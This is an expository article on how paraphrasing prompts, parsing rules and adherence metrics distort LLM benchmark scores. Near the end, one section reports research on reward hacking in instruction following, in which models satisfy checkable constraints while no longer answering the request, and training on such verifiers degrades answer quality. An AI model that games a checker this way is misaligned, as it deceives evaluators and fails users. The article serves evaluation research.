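Small changes in the wording of an instruction can change scores a lot. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models, all now old, on 39 tasks with about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in "Write a word that excludes the letter" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%, but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model of the same family, from 19% to 81%.

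Some of the low scores are informative because they are well below chance. One instruction had the form "Which word is a rhyme for 'lake', 'cake' or 'list'?" (the words here are invented). OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% with this instruction, and 85% when a colon replaced the comma after the first quoted word. Picking one of the two options at random would score about 50%. If the model's choices were at least that accurate, at most 16% of its responses contained a choice that the scorer could recognise. The alternative is that the model systematically picked the word that doesn't rhyme.

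One possible explanation is that the comma turns the three words into a single list, so the instruction can be read as asking for a rhyme for any of them, and "bake" would be a good reply. The colon rules out this reading. If the model read the instruction that way, it did a different but reasonable task. The accuracies can't confirm this, and the explanation doesn't fit every case. In another instruction, where a dash already separated the options, changing "the word that rhymes" to "a word that rhymes" raised the same model's accuracy from 3% to 78%.

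Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing models on many wordings and reporting the average score, the best score or a combination, depending on the purpose. This is good advice for comparing models, but these scores don't separate the different causes of failure. Comparing the best score with the average can still help narrow them down. On one rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best wording and 17% on average. Since the model can reach 74%, it evidently knows much of what it needs to, so ignorance of rhymes can't be the main reason it fails with other wordings.

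In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) applied 26 kinds of rewording to the instructions for 120 tasks to see which ones help, using five models from that year. Averaged over the models, changes to word forms such as modal verbs raised sentiment analysis scores by 15.6% and lowered question rewriting scores by 4.7%. On summarisation, the same kinds of change raised Command R+'s score by 23.6% and lowered LLaMA 3 8B's score by 16.4%.

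The scorer was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a response shares, in order, with a reference answer. In one published example, LLaMA 3 responded to a prompt to summarize a cat food review and to 26 variants of that prompt. Of the 27 responses, "Great Value" scored the maximum of 1.00 and fifteen scored zero, including "Perfect for Multiple Cats", "Cats loved the food" and "Positive". The first two of these zero-scoring responses are adequate summaries, while "Positive" looks like a sentiment label. A researcher who saw only the scores could not pick out the one response in which the model probably performed a different task.

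The example also shows how much of a change in score could be chance. One of the 26 variants, called "identity", is supposed to leave the prompt unchanged, but its response scored 0.00, while the original's scored 0.33. Wahle and colleagues calculate the possible gain as the median of the variants that beat the original, here 0.67, and count those that did worse in a separate figure for the possible loss. Random variation alone would therefore produce both gains and losses. Based on a test at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), they attribute most of the gain to the rewording, but they concede that they can't fully exclude chance.

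In other cases the request itself changed. Asking for a "concise headline" instead of a "headline" raised one score from 0.60 to 0.78. The rewording added a requirement, and if the reference headlines were short, a model that followed the new instruction would score higher without being any better at writing headlines. One group of rewordings deliberately includes prompts that are not paraphrases of the original.

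Wahle and colleagues also removed tasks such as detecting toxic language from the final analysis, because the models often refused to do them. That is defensible, but it excludes tasks where the on-task rate was visibly low, so the averages describe the tasks that the models refused less often. Wahle's later thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, describes the gains as a boost to the models' capabilities. The scores don't establish this, since a model can also gain points by doing the requested task more often or by phrasing its answer more like the reference.

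An accuracy score can also hide a change of task in multiple-choice tests, though these seem to leave less room for one. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had two models with 7 billion parameters answer about 600 school science questions. Each model also answered versions reworded by the other model, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Most of the changed answers went from right to wrong, but a fair number went from wrong to right.

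The largest drop was Mistral-7B's, from 84% to 74% on the easier questions. If off-task responses earned nothing, that is what we would see if the model answered as well as before but did something else on 12% of the items. It is also what we would see if it stayed on task and got worse. Navarro Carranza discusses three further possibilities:

- The models may have seen the original questions in training, so that their original scores partly reflect memory.
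- Some rewordings added or omitted information.
- The demand for a fixed answer format may have caused errors of its own.

The second is a serious concern because the automatic checks did not compare meanings. They tested only whether a rewording was non-empty, different from the original and long enough.

Larger samples don't make a change of task visible in an accuracy score. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) estimates the spread of accuracy for each model and dataset from 1,000 samples of paraphrased questions, and checks whether the ranking of the models changes. This is a good way to show how much a published score depends on the wording of the questions, but each of the 1,000 accuracies still combines on-task and off-task responses in unknown proportions.

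### Was the model attempting the question?

The experiments so far mostly used models trained to follow instructions. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Researchers often give base models reasoning tests and treat wrong answers as failures of reasoning. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that this is a mistake, because nobody knows whether a base model is attempting the question.

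Chan and colleagues argue that a base model learns to produce likely text, which includes wrong answers even in good sources. A textbook may print a question, follow it with a mistaken answer and then explain the mistake. A base model given a multiple-choice question could continue in the same way, with "C. The answer is incorrect because…". Common scoring programs would take the "C", ignore the rest and record a failure of reasoning. A wrong answer may therefore come from poor reasoning or from the model doing a task other than answering correctly. They call this uncertainty the instruction-following confound.

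They also tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One type of prompt was "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The valid conclusion is "Sam made dinner", but a model can produce it without logic by finding the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that followed it. The other type replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner." The same copying rule then gives "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, since Sam might have made dinner anyway.

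Across 7,600 prompts of each type, most models usually gave the conclusion that the copying rule predicted, whether or not it was valid. On a test with only the first type, they would have appeared to reason logically.

This is good evidence that correct conclusions can come from a process that doesn't depend on logic, but weaker evidence that the models weren't attempting the task. The prompts contained no instruction, and a person who tried to reason but took "if" to mean "if and only if" would give the same answers. The experiment also didn't include instruction-tuned models. If they had made the same errors, the pattern couldn't show that base models differ from them. The case for the confound therefore rests mainly on the argument about training.

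Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by asking which task the response performs instead of what the model is trying to do. If a response gives C and then explains why C is wrong, the explanation shows that the response is demonstrating a mistake. A response that is only a letter includes no explanation to show which task it performs.

Chan and colleagues think instruction tuning controls the confound well enough, though they don't claim a guarantee. Its training examples show instructions followed by successful responses, with special markers separating the two, so a wrong answer from a tuned model is more likely to be a real failure of reasoning.

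How well instruction tuning keeps a model on task depends heavily on the prompt. Models rarely misread Yang and colleagues' short factual questions, so accuracy and conditional accuracy could differ only slightly there. But when a passage ended in a question, even tuned models such as GPT-4o mostly did something other than translate it. Attributing their low translation scores to poor translation skill would be the error Chan and colleagues warn about. Instruction tuning is a good reason to expect a high on-task rate, but a researcher testing whether that rate holds under a reworded instruction can't assume that it does.

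The confound also affects comparisons between a base model and its tuned version. Chan and colleagues accept that base models' scores are useful for predicting scores after tuning, but note that the improvement combines better reasoning with better instruction-following. Suppose a base model attempts 60% of the questions and gets 70% of those right, for an accuracy of 42%. After tuning, it attempts 98% and gets 72% of those right, for about 71%. Of the 29 points gained, about 27 come from attempting more questions and only 2 from answering them better.

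A small off-task rate may matter more as models improve. The tuned model in this example fails on about 29% of questions, and only 2 of those 29 points come from off-task answers. If its conditional accuracy rose to 98%, it would fail on about 4%, and half of those failures would be off task. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of this when they let GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering. Its calculation errors largely disappeared, but answering the wrong problem remained a common way to fail.

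## Is a change of output format a change of task or a scoring fault?

Suppose the experimenter with the kettle review makes her instruction stricter: "Label this review positive or negative. Reply with one word." One model replies "Negative." and another replies "The review is negative." Both labels are correct, but the second response breaks the one-word limit. A strict parser that accepts only a bare label marks it wrong, while a lenient parser that looks for the label anywhere in the response marks it correct.

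Output format is one of the five parts of Yang and colleagues' task signature, so by that criterion the second model did a different task. That seems strict, since the model labelled the review correctly, and some researchers would blame the parser. Others would reply that the model wrote four words when the instruction required one. Much of the dispute over whether language models are sensitive to paraphrase stems from this disagreement.

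### When only the answer matters

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models, the newest from April 2025, on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates each. Where possible, they scored each model twice, once with a fixed rule and once with a judge model that compared the response with the correct answer.

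On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 under the fixed rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation of the 12 scores was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the judge, it was 0.005, and the mean accuracy was about 90%. Random guessing among four options would earn 25%, so anyone who relied on the fixed rule would conclude that a badly chosen template left Gemma-2 unable to answer science questions better than chance.

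Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the order never changed and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Each row below compares the same models under both methods.

| Question set | Fixed rule | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (4 models) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA, multiple-choice science (4 models) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
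| GPQA (4 models) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA, questions about stories (4 models) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH, open-ended maths problems (7 models) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

These rows use very different fixed rules. The NarrativeQA rule counts the words that a response shares with the correct answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years". None of the templates demanded digits, so this is a scoring fault. The MATH rule simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. It was as stable as the judge, so a carefully built fixed rule can work well.

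For the multiple-choice questions, the fixed rule compared the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the prompt, without using a written response. This method suits the templates badly. Five of the twelve tell the model to answer in a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and four number the options instead of lettering them. A model that follows the set phrase would begin with "I", so the probability it gives to a bare option at that point may be a poor guide to the option it would have chosen. The judge, however, read what the model wrote. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against scoring by probabilities when templates vary, and weaker evidence against parsers that read text.

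Newer models alone don't explain why the problem has shrunk. When Hua and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, scoring with the judge raised its mean accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02.

They conclude that prompt templates have little effect on whether an answer is correct. Their human check supports this for the averages but much less for individual questions. Three students marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all wrong on only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% for ARC-Challenge and 73% over all six sets. With only 50 questions, the true GPQA figure could plausibly be between about 38% and 66%, but even at 66%, correctness would depend on the template for about a third of the questions. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others in the average, as they did in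 Zhang and colleagues' experiment with meaningless text.

The models always chose the most probable next word, so the templates probably caused the changes, not random variation. Gemma-2 may still not have misread any of the questions. GPQA is hard, and when a model gives several options similar probabilities, a trivial change in the prompt can change its answer. But Gemma-2's answers were much more consistent than pure guessing, which would have left only about 3% of them unchanged.

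Hua and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore everything except the final answer. If a template required the response "Option B" and the model wrote three paragraphs ending in B, the judge would mark it correct. The results are good evidence that average accuracy was stable, but the experiment did not measure whether the models followed the twelve different format instructions.

### How parsers lose and invent answers

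A parser error can look exactly like an effect of the prompt's wording. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Mistral-7B had to answer questions from several sets and state its confidence as a number. On a sentiment test, the parser could read that number in at least 94% of answers for three wordings of the prompt, but in only 0.2% for a fourth. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the fourth wording's rates substantially, but they stayed below 80% on three of the five question sets. Confidence figures from the fourth wording would probably not be based on a representative sample of answers.

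Parsing failures also vary between models and between tests. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a fixed rule failed on 98.7% of the responses from EuroLLM-1.7B to an easy set of science questions, but on almost none from the version with 9 billion parameters. Comparing their scores would mostly measure which model wrote its answers in a form that the rule could find. For the smallest Gemma-3 model, failures rose from 0.1% on ARC-Challenge to 14.5% on the harder MMLU-Pro. If failures are also more common on the harder items within a test, excluding the unparsed responses distorts accuracy just as excluding off-task responses does.

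Some unreadable responses were never finished. Researchers usually cap the length of a response, and a model that reasons aloud may hit the cap before it reaches an answer. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) separates these cases from format mismatches, in which the model answered in prose without choosing a letter or put the letter where the parser could not find it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the parser failed on between 5.4% and 12.4% of responses. A response cut off at the cap isn't evidence of what format the model would have used or whether it knew the answer. The software that runs a model normally records why each response ended, so researchers can count these cases without reading the responses.

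Fixing the parser doesn't always remove the whole effect. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 articles from the AG News dataset into four categories, and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. They measured performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is averaged here over the categories. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.907 with no examples. With five examples, it scored 0.256 under the original parser and 0.785 under a corrected one. The parser error therefore accounted for most of the apparent drop, but a drop of about 0.12 remained.

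Dwivedi and Soni say the original parser missed labels embedded in longer sentences, but the code they print already searches for a label anywhere in the response. Something else must have gone wrong, and it's hard to tell what without the responses. This is a good reason to read a sample of unparsed responses before deciding why the parser failed.

The writer of the prompt can also be at fault. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) examines failures of language models that work through a task in several steps. In 45% of failing runs and none of the successful ones, the answer was correct but had explanatory text around it. The paper traces this and several other common failures to prompts that did not specify the expected behaviour. If a prompt does not ask for the answer alone, a model that adds an explanation breaks no instruction, and a scorer that marks it wrong is applying a rule the prompt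 did not state.

A more lenient parser makes the opposite kind of error. If a model replies "This is not a positive review", a parser that searches for "positive" will find it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity knowledge tests, describes a case in which a model mentioned the correct type of software weakness while reasoning, then contradicted itself and never settled on an answer. A parser that accepted the correct term anywhere would have given it full marks. The audit's judge model, which had instructions not to build an answer out of passing mentions, recorded no answer.

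### When the form was part of the request

Parser errors are measurement errors, and fixing them makes the score more accurate. The case is different when the experimenter wanted a particular format. If a program has to read the response and can't, it doesn't help the person running the program that the response contains the label.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, made the form part of the task. They gave eight open models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters 4,000 items from AG News, with one original instruction and three paraphrases, and ran each combination three times. The instruction was to classify the item and return the result in JSON, a text format that stores each value under a named field so that a program can read it. The response needed three fields:

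- the category
- a passage of 5 to 10 words, copied from the item, that supports the category
- a list of three shorter phrases copied from the item

Maiti and Chowdhury then measured form in three ways. The JSON-extractable rate is the share of responses that contain a valid JSON object, even with other text around it. The JSON-only rate is the share that consist only of one JSON object. The execution-valid rate is the share whose object meets the requirements for the three fields, including the word limits and exact copying. To compare the classifications, they searched each response for a category, even if its JSON was broken, and checked whether that category matched the one given under the original wording. The table shows the two models with the sharpest contrasts between paraphrases that broke the form and those that left it intact.

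| Model and wording | JSON-extractable | JSON-only | Execution-valid | Same label as under original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 98.6% | 13.6% | 50.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 13.5% | 58.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 94.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | – |
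| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 1 | 14.8% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 2 | 27.8% | 5.8% | 15.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 3 | 96.0% | 13.2% | 44.7% | 93.9% |

Under paraphrase 1, Qwen almost never returned what the instruction required, yet it put 94.1% of the items in the same category as it had under the original wording. Both labels could be wrong, so agreement doesn't measure accuracy, but it is the right measure of whether the rewording changed the classification. Chance doesn't explain the drop in compliant output, because when Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original wording three times, Qwen was consistent about producing extractable JSON on 98.4% of items.

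Other models behaved differently. Mistral-7B's execution-valid rate stayed between 40.8% and 43.5% under all four wordings. When the prompt was reworded, Olmo-3-7B's labels matched those from the original wording only 20% to 35% of the time. But even with the original wording, it gave the same label in all three runs for just 34% of items, so much of its instability was not caused by paraphrase.

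All four wordings forbid any text outside the JSON object, but the execution-valid rate doesn't penalise extra text, so Qwen could score 50.3% on it while returning JSON alone 13.6% of the time. No model exceeded 15.4% on the JSON-only rate under any wording. These models therefore normally broke the rule, and the paraphrases didn't cause it.

The execution-valid rate also includes requirements that have little to do with format. The paper prints a well-formed response from Qwen whose supporting passage, "Riley proves he belongs", is four words long. The response fails the 5-word minimum even though a program could read it. About half of Qwen's extractable responses to the original wording broke some requirement of this sort, as did about 98% of those to paraphrase 1. The fall from 50.3% to 0.7% therefore reflects both fewer responses with readable JSON and lower compliance among the responses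 that still had it.

(The paper also gives an "execution agreement rate" that is best ignored. By its stated definition, it counts only pairs in which both responses are valid. For Qwen and paraphrase 1 the reported rate is 16.4%, which is impossible if only 0.7% of the responses to that paraphrase were valid.)

Truncation could explain the failures, since Maiti and Chowdhury capped responses at 150 tokens (words or parts of words). The high label agreement can't rule this out, because the category comes first in the object and would usually survive truncation. But the cap was clearly long enough for the task, since 98.6% of Qwen's responses under the original wording contained a complete object. The failure that the paper prints is also malformed rather than unfinished, because it lists the three phrases without the square brackets that JSON requires around a list. Truncation could still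 have contributed if a paraphrase led a model to write more text before the JSON. The paper doesn't report how many responses reached the cap, so the share of failures caused by truncation is unknown.

Some of Qwen's failures may also have been reasonable readings of paraphrases that had dropped a requirement. The original instruction and paraphrase 2 both contain the words "valid JSON object" and call the three phrases a "list". Paraphrases 1 and 3, on which Qwen failed, do neither. They require only that the field "contain" three distinct pieces of text. A model could do that by putting all three phrases in a single string, which would be valid JSON but would fail the scorer's check for a list.

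This can't be the whole explanation. Every wording requires JSON, and the printed response without brackets isn't JSON, so it fails however the instruction is interpreted. Llama-3-8B also showed the opposite pattern, failing on paraphrase 2, which has both of the missing expressions, and doing well on paraphrase 3, which has neither. Wording clearly affected the form of the responses, but no single change explains the results for both models.

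Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, report a similar failure on more varied tasks. They took 150 prompts, wrote five variants of each, and gave all 900 prompts to five compact models from 2025. Some of the prompts were closed-form, requiring a bare label or a single choice. Only about 22% of the responses to variants of these prompts contained the correct label anywhere as a whole word. Liu and Meng describe the rest as having drifted away from the possible answers entirely, often into conversational prose.

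The 22% is hard to interpret as a measure of form. The requested form was a bare label, but a paragraph of prose counts as a success if it includes the correct label, and a bare label counts as a failure if it is incorrect.

The meaning of the 78% depends even more on whether each variant repeated the demand for a bare label. Liu and Meng call the variants content-preserving and compare the responses with "the format the original task asked for", but neither description settles the question. If the variants did repeat the demand, the models usually either ignored a clear instruction or got the label wrong. If they didn't, a model that answered a conversational question in conversational prose did nothing wrong, and the 78% partly measures how often models failed to guess a requirement that only the original prompt contained. Until this is known, the figure shouldn't count as evidence that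 models abandon formats they have been told to use.

Larger models also fail to follow required formats. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each prompt contained a schema, a formal description of the fields a response must have and the limits on each. Of 3,997 responses, 1,126 broke the schema or could not be read. Verma compared models and schemas, not paraphrases, so the failures don't measure sensitivity to wording, but they show that a model asked for JSON still can't be assumed to return it in the required form.

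In the most common failure, the models put the JSON inside a markdown fence, a pair of markers that makes text display as code. A strict parser rejects such a response, although a person would hardly notice the markers. When Verma removed the fences from 681 failed responses and checked them again, only 48.0% passed. The rest had a second fault, usually a field that was too long, which the original error message had not mentioned.

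Assuming that every fence was harmless would have been wrong about half the time, and so would assuming that the fence was the only fault. The hidden faults also distorted comparisons between prompts. When Verma changed the prompt to discourage fences, length failures seemed to increase, but the fences had probably been hiding them before.

In another of Verma's examples, a GPT-5.6 model had to turn the name of each entity into an identifier starting with a lower-case letter. For a street address, it returned "888_7th_avenue", which is faithful to the name but breaks the rule. "building_888_7th_avenue" would have met the rule, but the instruction didn't say how to handle names that start with a number, so it's hard to say what a good response would have been. The model did the right operation but got the form wrong, and a stricter parser or a more generous judge would each capture only one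 of those facts.

Developers can avoid many of these failures with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every next token that would break the required form. However, as Verma points out, it can't check that two fields agree with each other. It can also hide evidence that a model was performing a different task, which is a serious problem for researchers trying to identify the task. If the software permits only "positive" or "negative", a model that would have written "frustrated" must give one of those labels, and its response appears to be on task.

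### Scoring the answer and the form separately

The results of Hua and colleagues and of Maiti and Chowdhury conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that answers were mostly steady when the wording changed. Maiti and Chowdhury also measured the form of the answers, which varied widely for some models. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge in multiple-choice tests can therefore fairly be called an "artefact", but a model that returns readable JSON for one wording and broken JSON for another has changed its behaviour.

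Whether a change of output format counts as task substitution depends on what the experimenter requested. If she only wanted to know the category, the format was not part of the task. If she specified JSON because a program had to read it, a response that isn't JSON doesn't meet the request, but grouping it with summaries or refusals would be misleading. It is safest to record the operation, the format and the correctness of the answer separately.

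Suppose an experimenter collects 100 responses to "Label this review positive or negative. Reply with one word." and 100 responses to a rewording that still asks for a positive or negative label in one word.

| Kind of response | Original wording | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, one word | 86 | 48 |
| Correct label, more than one word | 4 | 33 |
| Wrong label, one word | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong label, more than one word | 1 | 3 |
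| Different task, such as a summary | 0 | 10 |

A strict parser credits only the first row, while a judge that scores only correctness credits the first two. The other measures in the next table come from the same counts. Here, a response is on task if it labels the review, whatever its format.

| Measure | Original wording | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, strict parser | 86% | 48% |
| Accuracy, judge of correctness alone | 90% | 81% |
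| On-task rate | 100% | 90% |
| Form followed, among on-task responses | 95% | 60% |
| Conditional accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The strict parser's fall of 38 points exaggerates any loss of ability, since the model labelled reviews as well as before, with a conditional accuracy of 90% under both wordings. Of the 38 points, 29 come from correct labels in the wrong form and 9 from responses that did something else. The judge's fall of 9 points avoids most of this exaggeration, but it does not show that two fifths of the labels now break the one-word rule.

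An experimenter who needs a single word can count the format as part of the task and report that the on-task rate fell from 95% to 54%. One who doesn't can use the same table to report a fall from 100% to 90%. Real experiments would also need rows for refusals and for responses that reached the length cap.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) provides a precedent for separate columns. It used maths problems and told models to put the final answer in a box. Some responses had no box, and in others the model copied the placeholder from the prompt, so the box contained only the word "ANSWER". The paper lists the rates of both failures beside accuracy for 36 combinations of model and prompt, because accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The copied placeholder is the reverse of "The review is negative", because it would pass a check for the box alone even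 though the model had given no answer.

Separate columns don't help if the two wordings had different requirements. If the rewording in the invented experiment had left out "Reply with one word", the 36 longer labels would have been acceptable responses.

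## What do instruction-adherence scores show about the task performed?

Many instructions contain several requirements, such as a length limit, a word to include and a layout. Researchers usually check each one and combine the results into an adherence score, which is the share of stated requirements that a response meets. Many scoring methods cover only these requirements and not the task itself, so a response can get a perfect score even if the model performed the wrong task.

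### How researchers compute adherence

Suppose a model is given the review of the leaking kettle and the instruction "Summarise this review in at most 15 words. Mention the kettle and use no commas". The instruction has four requirements: a summary of the review, at most 15 words, the word "kettle" and no commas. The model writes "Here is the summary, as you asked:" on one line and "The kettle leaked and the shop was slow to reply." on the next.

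*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of requirement that a simple program can check, such as word limits and forbidden words. For the strict score, the program checks the response as written. For the loose score, it also checks seven edited versions, made by removing the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold text, or any combination of these. A requirement counts as met if the original or any edited version passes.

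In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. A person or a judge model answers the relevant questions for each response. The score is the fraction of questions answered yes, and even a small deviation counts as a no. The table applies both methods to the two-line response.

| Requirement | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench |
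|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the review | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| At most 15 words | No (17) | Yes | No |
| Contains "kettle" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No commas | No | Yes | No |
| Share met | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| All met | No | Yes | No |

Under the loose score, a response does not fail because of its opening line, which most readers would ignore anyway. Zhou and colleagues warn that the loose score can also pass responses that really do fail, such as one that is too long until the program removes a line. Different requirements can also pass on different versions of the response. If only the opening line mentioned the kettle, the full text would satisfy the keyword requirement and the shortened text would satisfy the word limit, although no single version would satisfy both.

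*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, up to five, and collects a new response at each level. In the kettle example, the initial instruction is "Summarise this review". Level 1 adds the word limit, level 2 the keyword and level 3 the ban on commas. If the model meets the word limit at level 1, meets the limit but omits the keyword at level 2, and meets all three constraints at level 3, the hard satisfaction rate, which is the share of responses that meet every constraint, is 100%, 0% and 100% at the three levels. The soft satisfaction rate, which is the share of constraints met, is 100%, 50% and 100%. A third measure counts how many consecutive levels the model passes from level 1, which here is one.

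FollowBench counts three requirements where InFoBench counts four. FollowBench's judge model receives the initial instruction but is asked to identify and judge only the added constraints, so it gives no separate verdict on whether the response summarises the review.

### Averaging requirements or demanding all of them

Two hypothetical models respond to the same 100 instructions, which have four requirements each. Model A breaks one requirement in every response. Model B meets all four in 75 responses and none in the other 25. Both have an average adherence of 75%, but the share of responses that meet all four requirements is 0% for A and 75% for B.

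A response that performs a different task will often break several requirements at once, so Model B's 25 complete failures are an obvious place to look for task substitution. But Model A never performs the requested task if the one requirement it keeps breaking is the operation. Neither figure shows this, because both count the operation like any other requirement.

In real results the two figures are usually closer together. Under IFEval's strict scoring, GPT-4 met 83.6% of requirements in 2023 and met all of them on 76.9% of prompts. IFEval has since become too easy to separate the best models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 met all requirements on 95.9% of prompts.

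Newer tests use more constraints or harder ones. IFBench, from 2025, has 58 new kinds of constraints that a program can check. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads one to three IFBench constraints over conversations with 4 to 10 user turns, and the final response has to meet all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 14 models, at 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. The pass rate for individual constraints was 37.5%.

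Most of these models passed about a third as often with three constraints as with one, whether their pass rate with one was 16% or 41%. If failures were independent and the constraints equally hard, a model that passed 41% of the time with one constraint would pass only about 17% as often with three, and a model that passed 16% of the time would pass less than 3% as often. Failures therefore seem to cluster in the same responses. Some of those responses may have ignored the instructions altogether, but some conversations may also be harder than others. The program can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't check whether the final response does what the user requested in the conversation.

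A second part of ComplexIF covers requirements such as tone and audience, which a judge model has to score. Switching judges changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking. Small differences between published scores may therefore come from the choice of judge.

### High adherence on the wrong task

One invented response to the instruction to summarise the kettle review is "Please send me a new kettle or refund my money." Another is "The kettle leaked from the start and the shop needed three weeks to answer the customer's email."

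| | "Please send me a new kettle…" | "The kettle leaked from the start…" |
|---|---|---|
| Performed task | Writing a complaint | Summarising |
| Length | 10 words | 17 words |
| Requirements a program can check | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All four requirements, equal weight | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All four met | No | No |

The program scores the first response, a complaint, above the second, although the complaint is useless as a summary and the second response needs only a small cut. Adding the operation as a fourth requirement makes the scores equal, and they stay equal if a response must meet all four requirements to pass.

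A response to an IFEval prompt can also pass without performing the requested task. In one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, and the only requirement that Zhou and colleagues mark as checkable is to use fewer than 487 words. A response under that limit would pass even if it gave the wrong name or was a poem about skating instead of an answer.

Current models sometimes satisfy a prompt's constraints without properly answering its request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave frontier models requests from IFBench with and without the added constraints. Three judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a proper explanation, which scored 9.33. When the prompt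 also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00. The program that checks the constraints gave this second response full marks.

Models with higher constraint scores tended to get lower ratings. All the models answered well without the constraints, and adding the constraints lowered ratings most for the models with the highest constraint scores. A company that chose a model by its IFBench score alone could easily pick one that answers requests worse.

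Instruction-adherence ratings don't measure task substitution directly. A string of numbers isn't an explanation, but a response rated 4 could be a thin answer to the right question. An awkward constraint may also make even a careful writer's answer worse.

Yoon and colleagues express what the program misses with Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and a response *y*:

p(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ p(*c* | *y*, *x*) × p(*y* | *x*)

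The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraints. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone. A constraint checker estimates only the first, and the response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scores low on the second.

The omission also matters when developers use the program's verdict as a reward in training. In five experiments on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training this way raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 44.9 but cut the average rating from 4.51 to 2.96. Yoon and colleagues then added a bonus for responses whose probability under the request alone fell within a target range. The constraint score rose less, to 34.6, but the rating held at 4.59. The range needs an upper limit because rewarding probability without one taught models to repeat phrases, so a high probability does not guarantee that a response performs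 the requested task.

### Scoring the operation first

A simple remedy is to check first whether the response performs the requested operation on the given input. If it doesn't, it scores zero, regardless of which other requirements it meets. Otherwise, the scorer counts how many of the remaining requirements it meets. Under this rule, the complaint about the kettle scores 0 and the long summary scores 2 of 3.

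Averaged over many responses, the gated score has two factors:

gated adherence = on-task rate × average adherence of the on-task responses

As with accuracy, the combined score alone doesn't show which factor fell, so a researcher should publish both.

Some existing tests come close to a gate. *XIFBench* (2025) turns the core instruction, as well as the constraints added to it, into yes-or-no questions. InFoBench does this too, and some of its later questions depend on the first. For a request to write a questionnaire for hotel guests, the first question is whether the text is a questionnaire, and the second is whether "the generated questionnaire" is for hotel guests. A response that isn't a questionnaire fails both. But questions about length or keywords don't depend on which operation the model performed, so a response that performs the wrong one can still earn those points.

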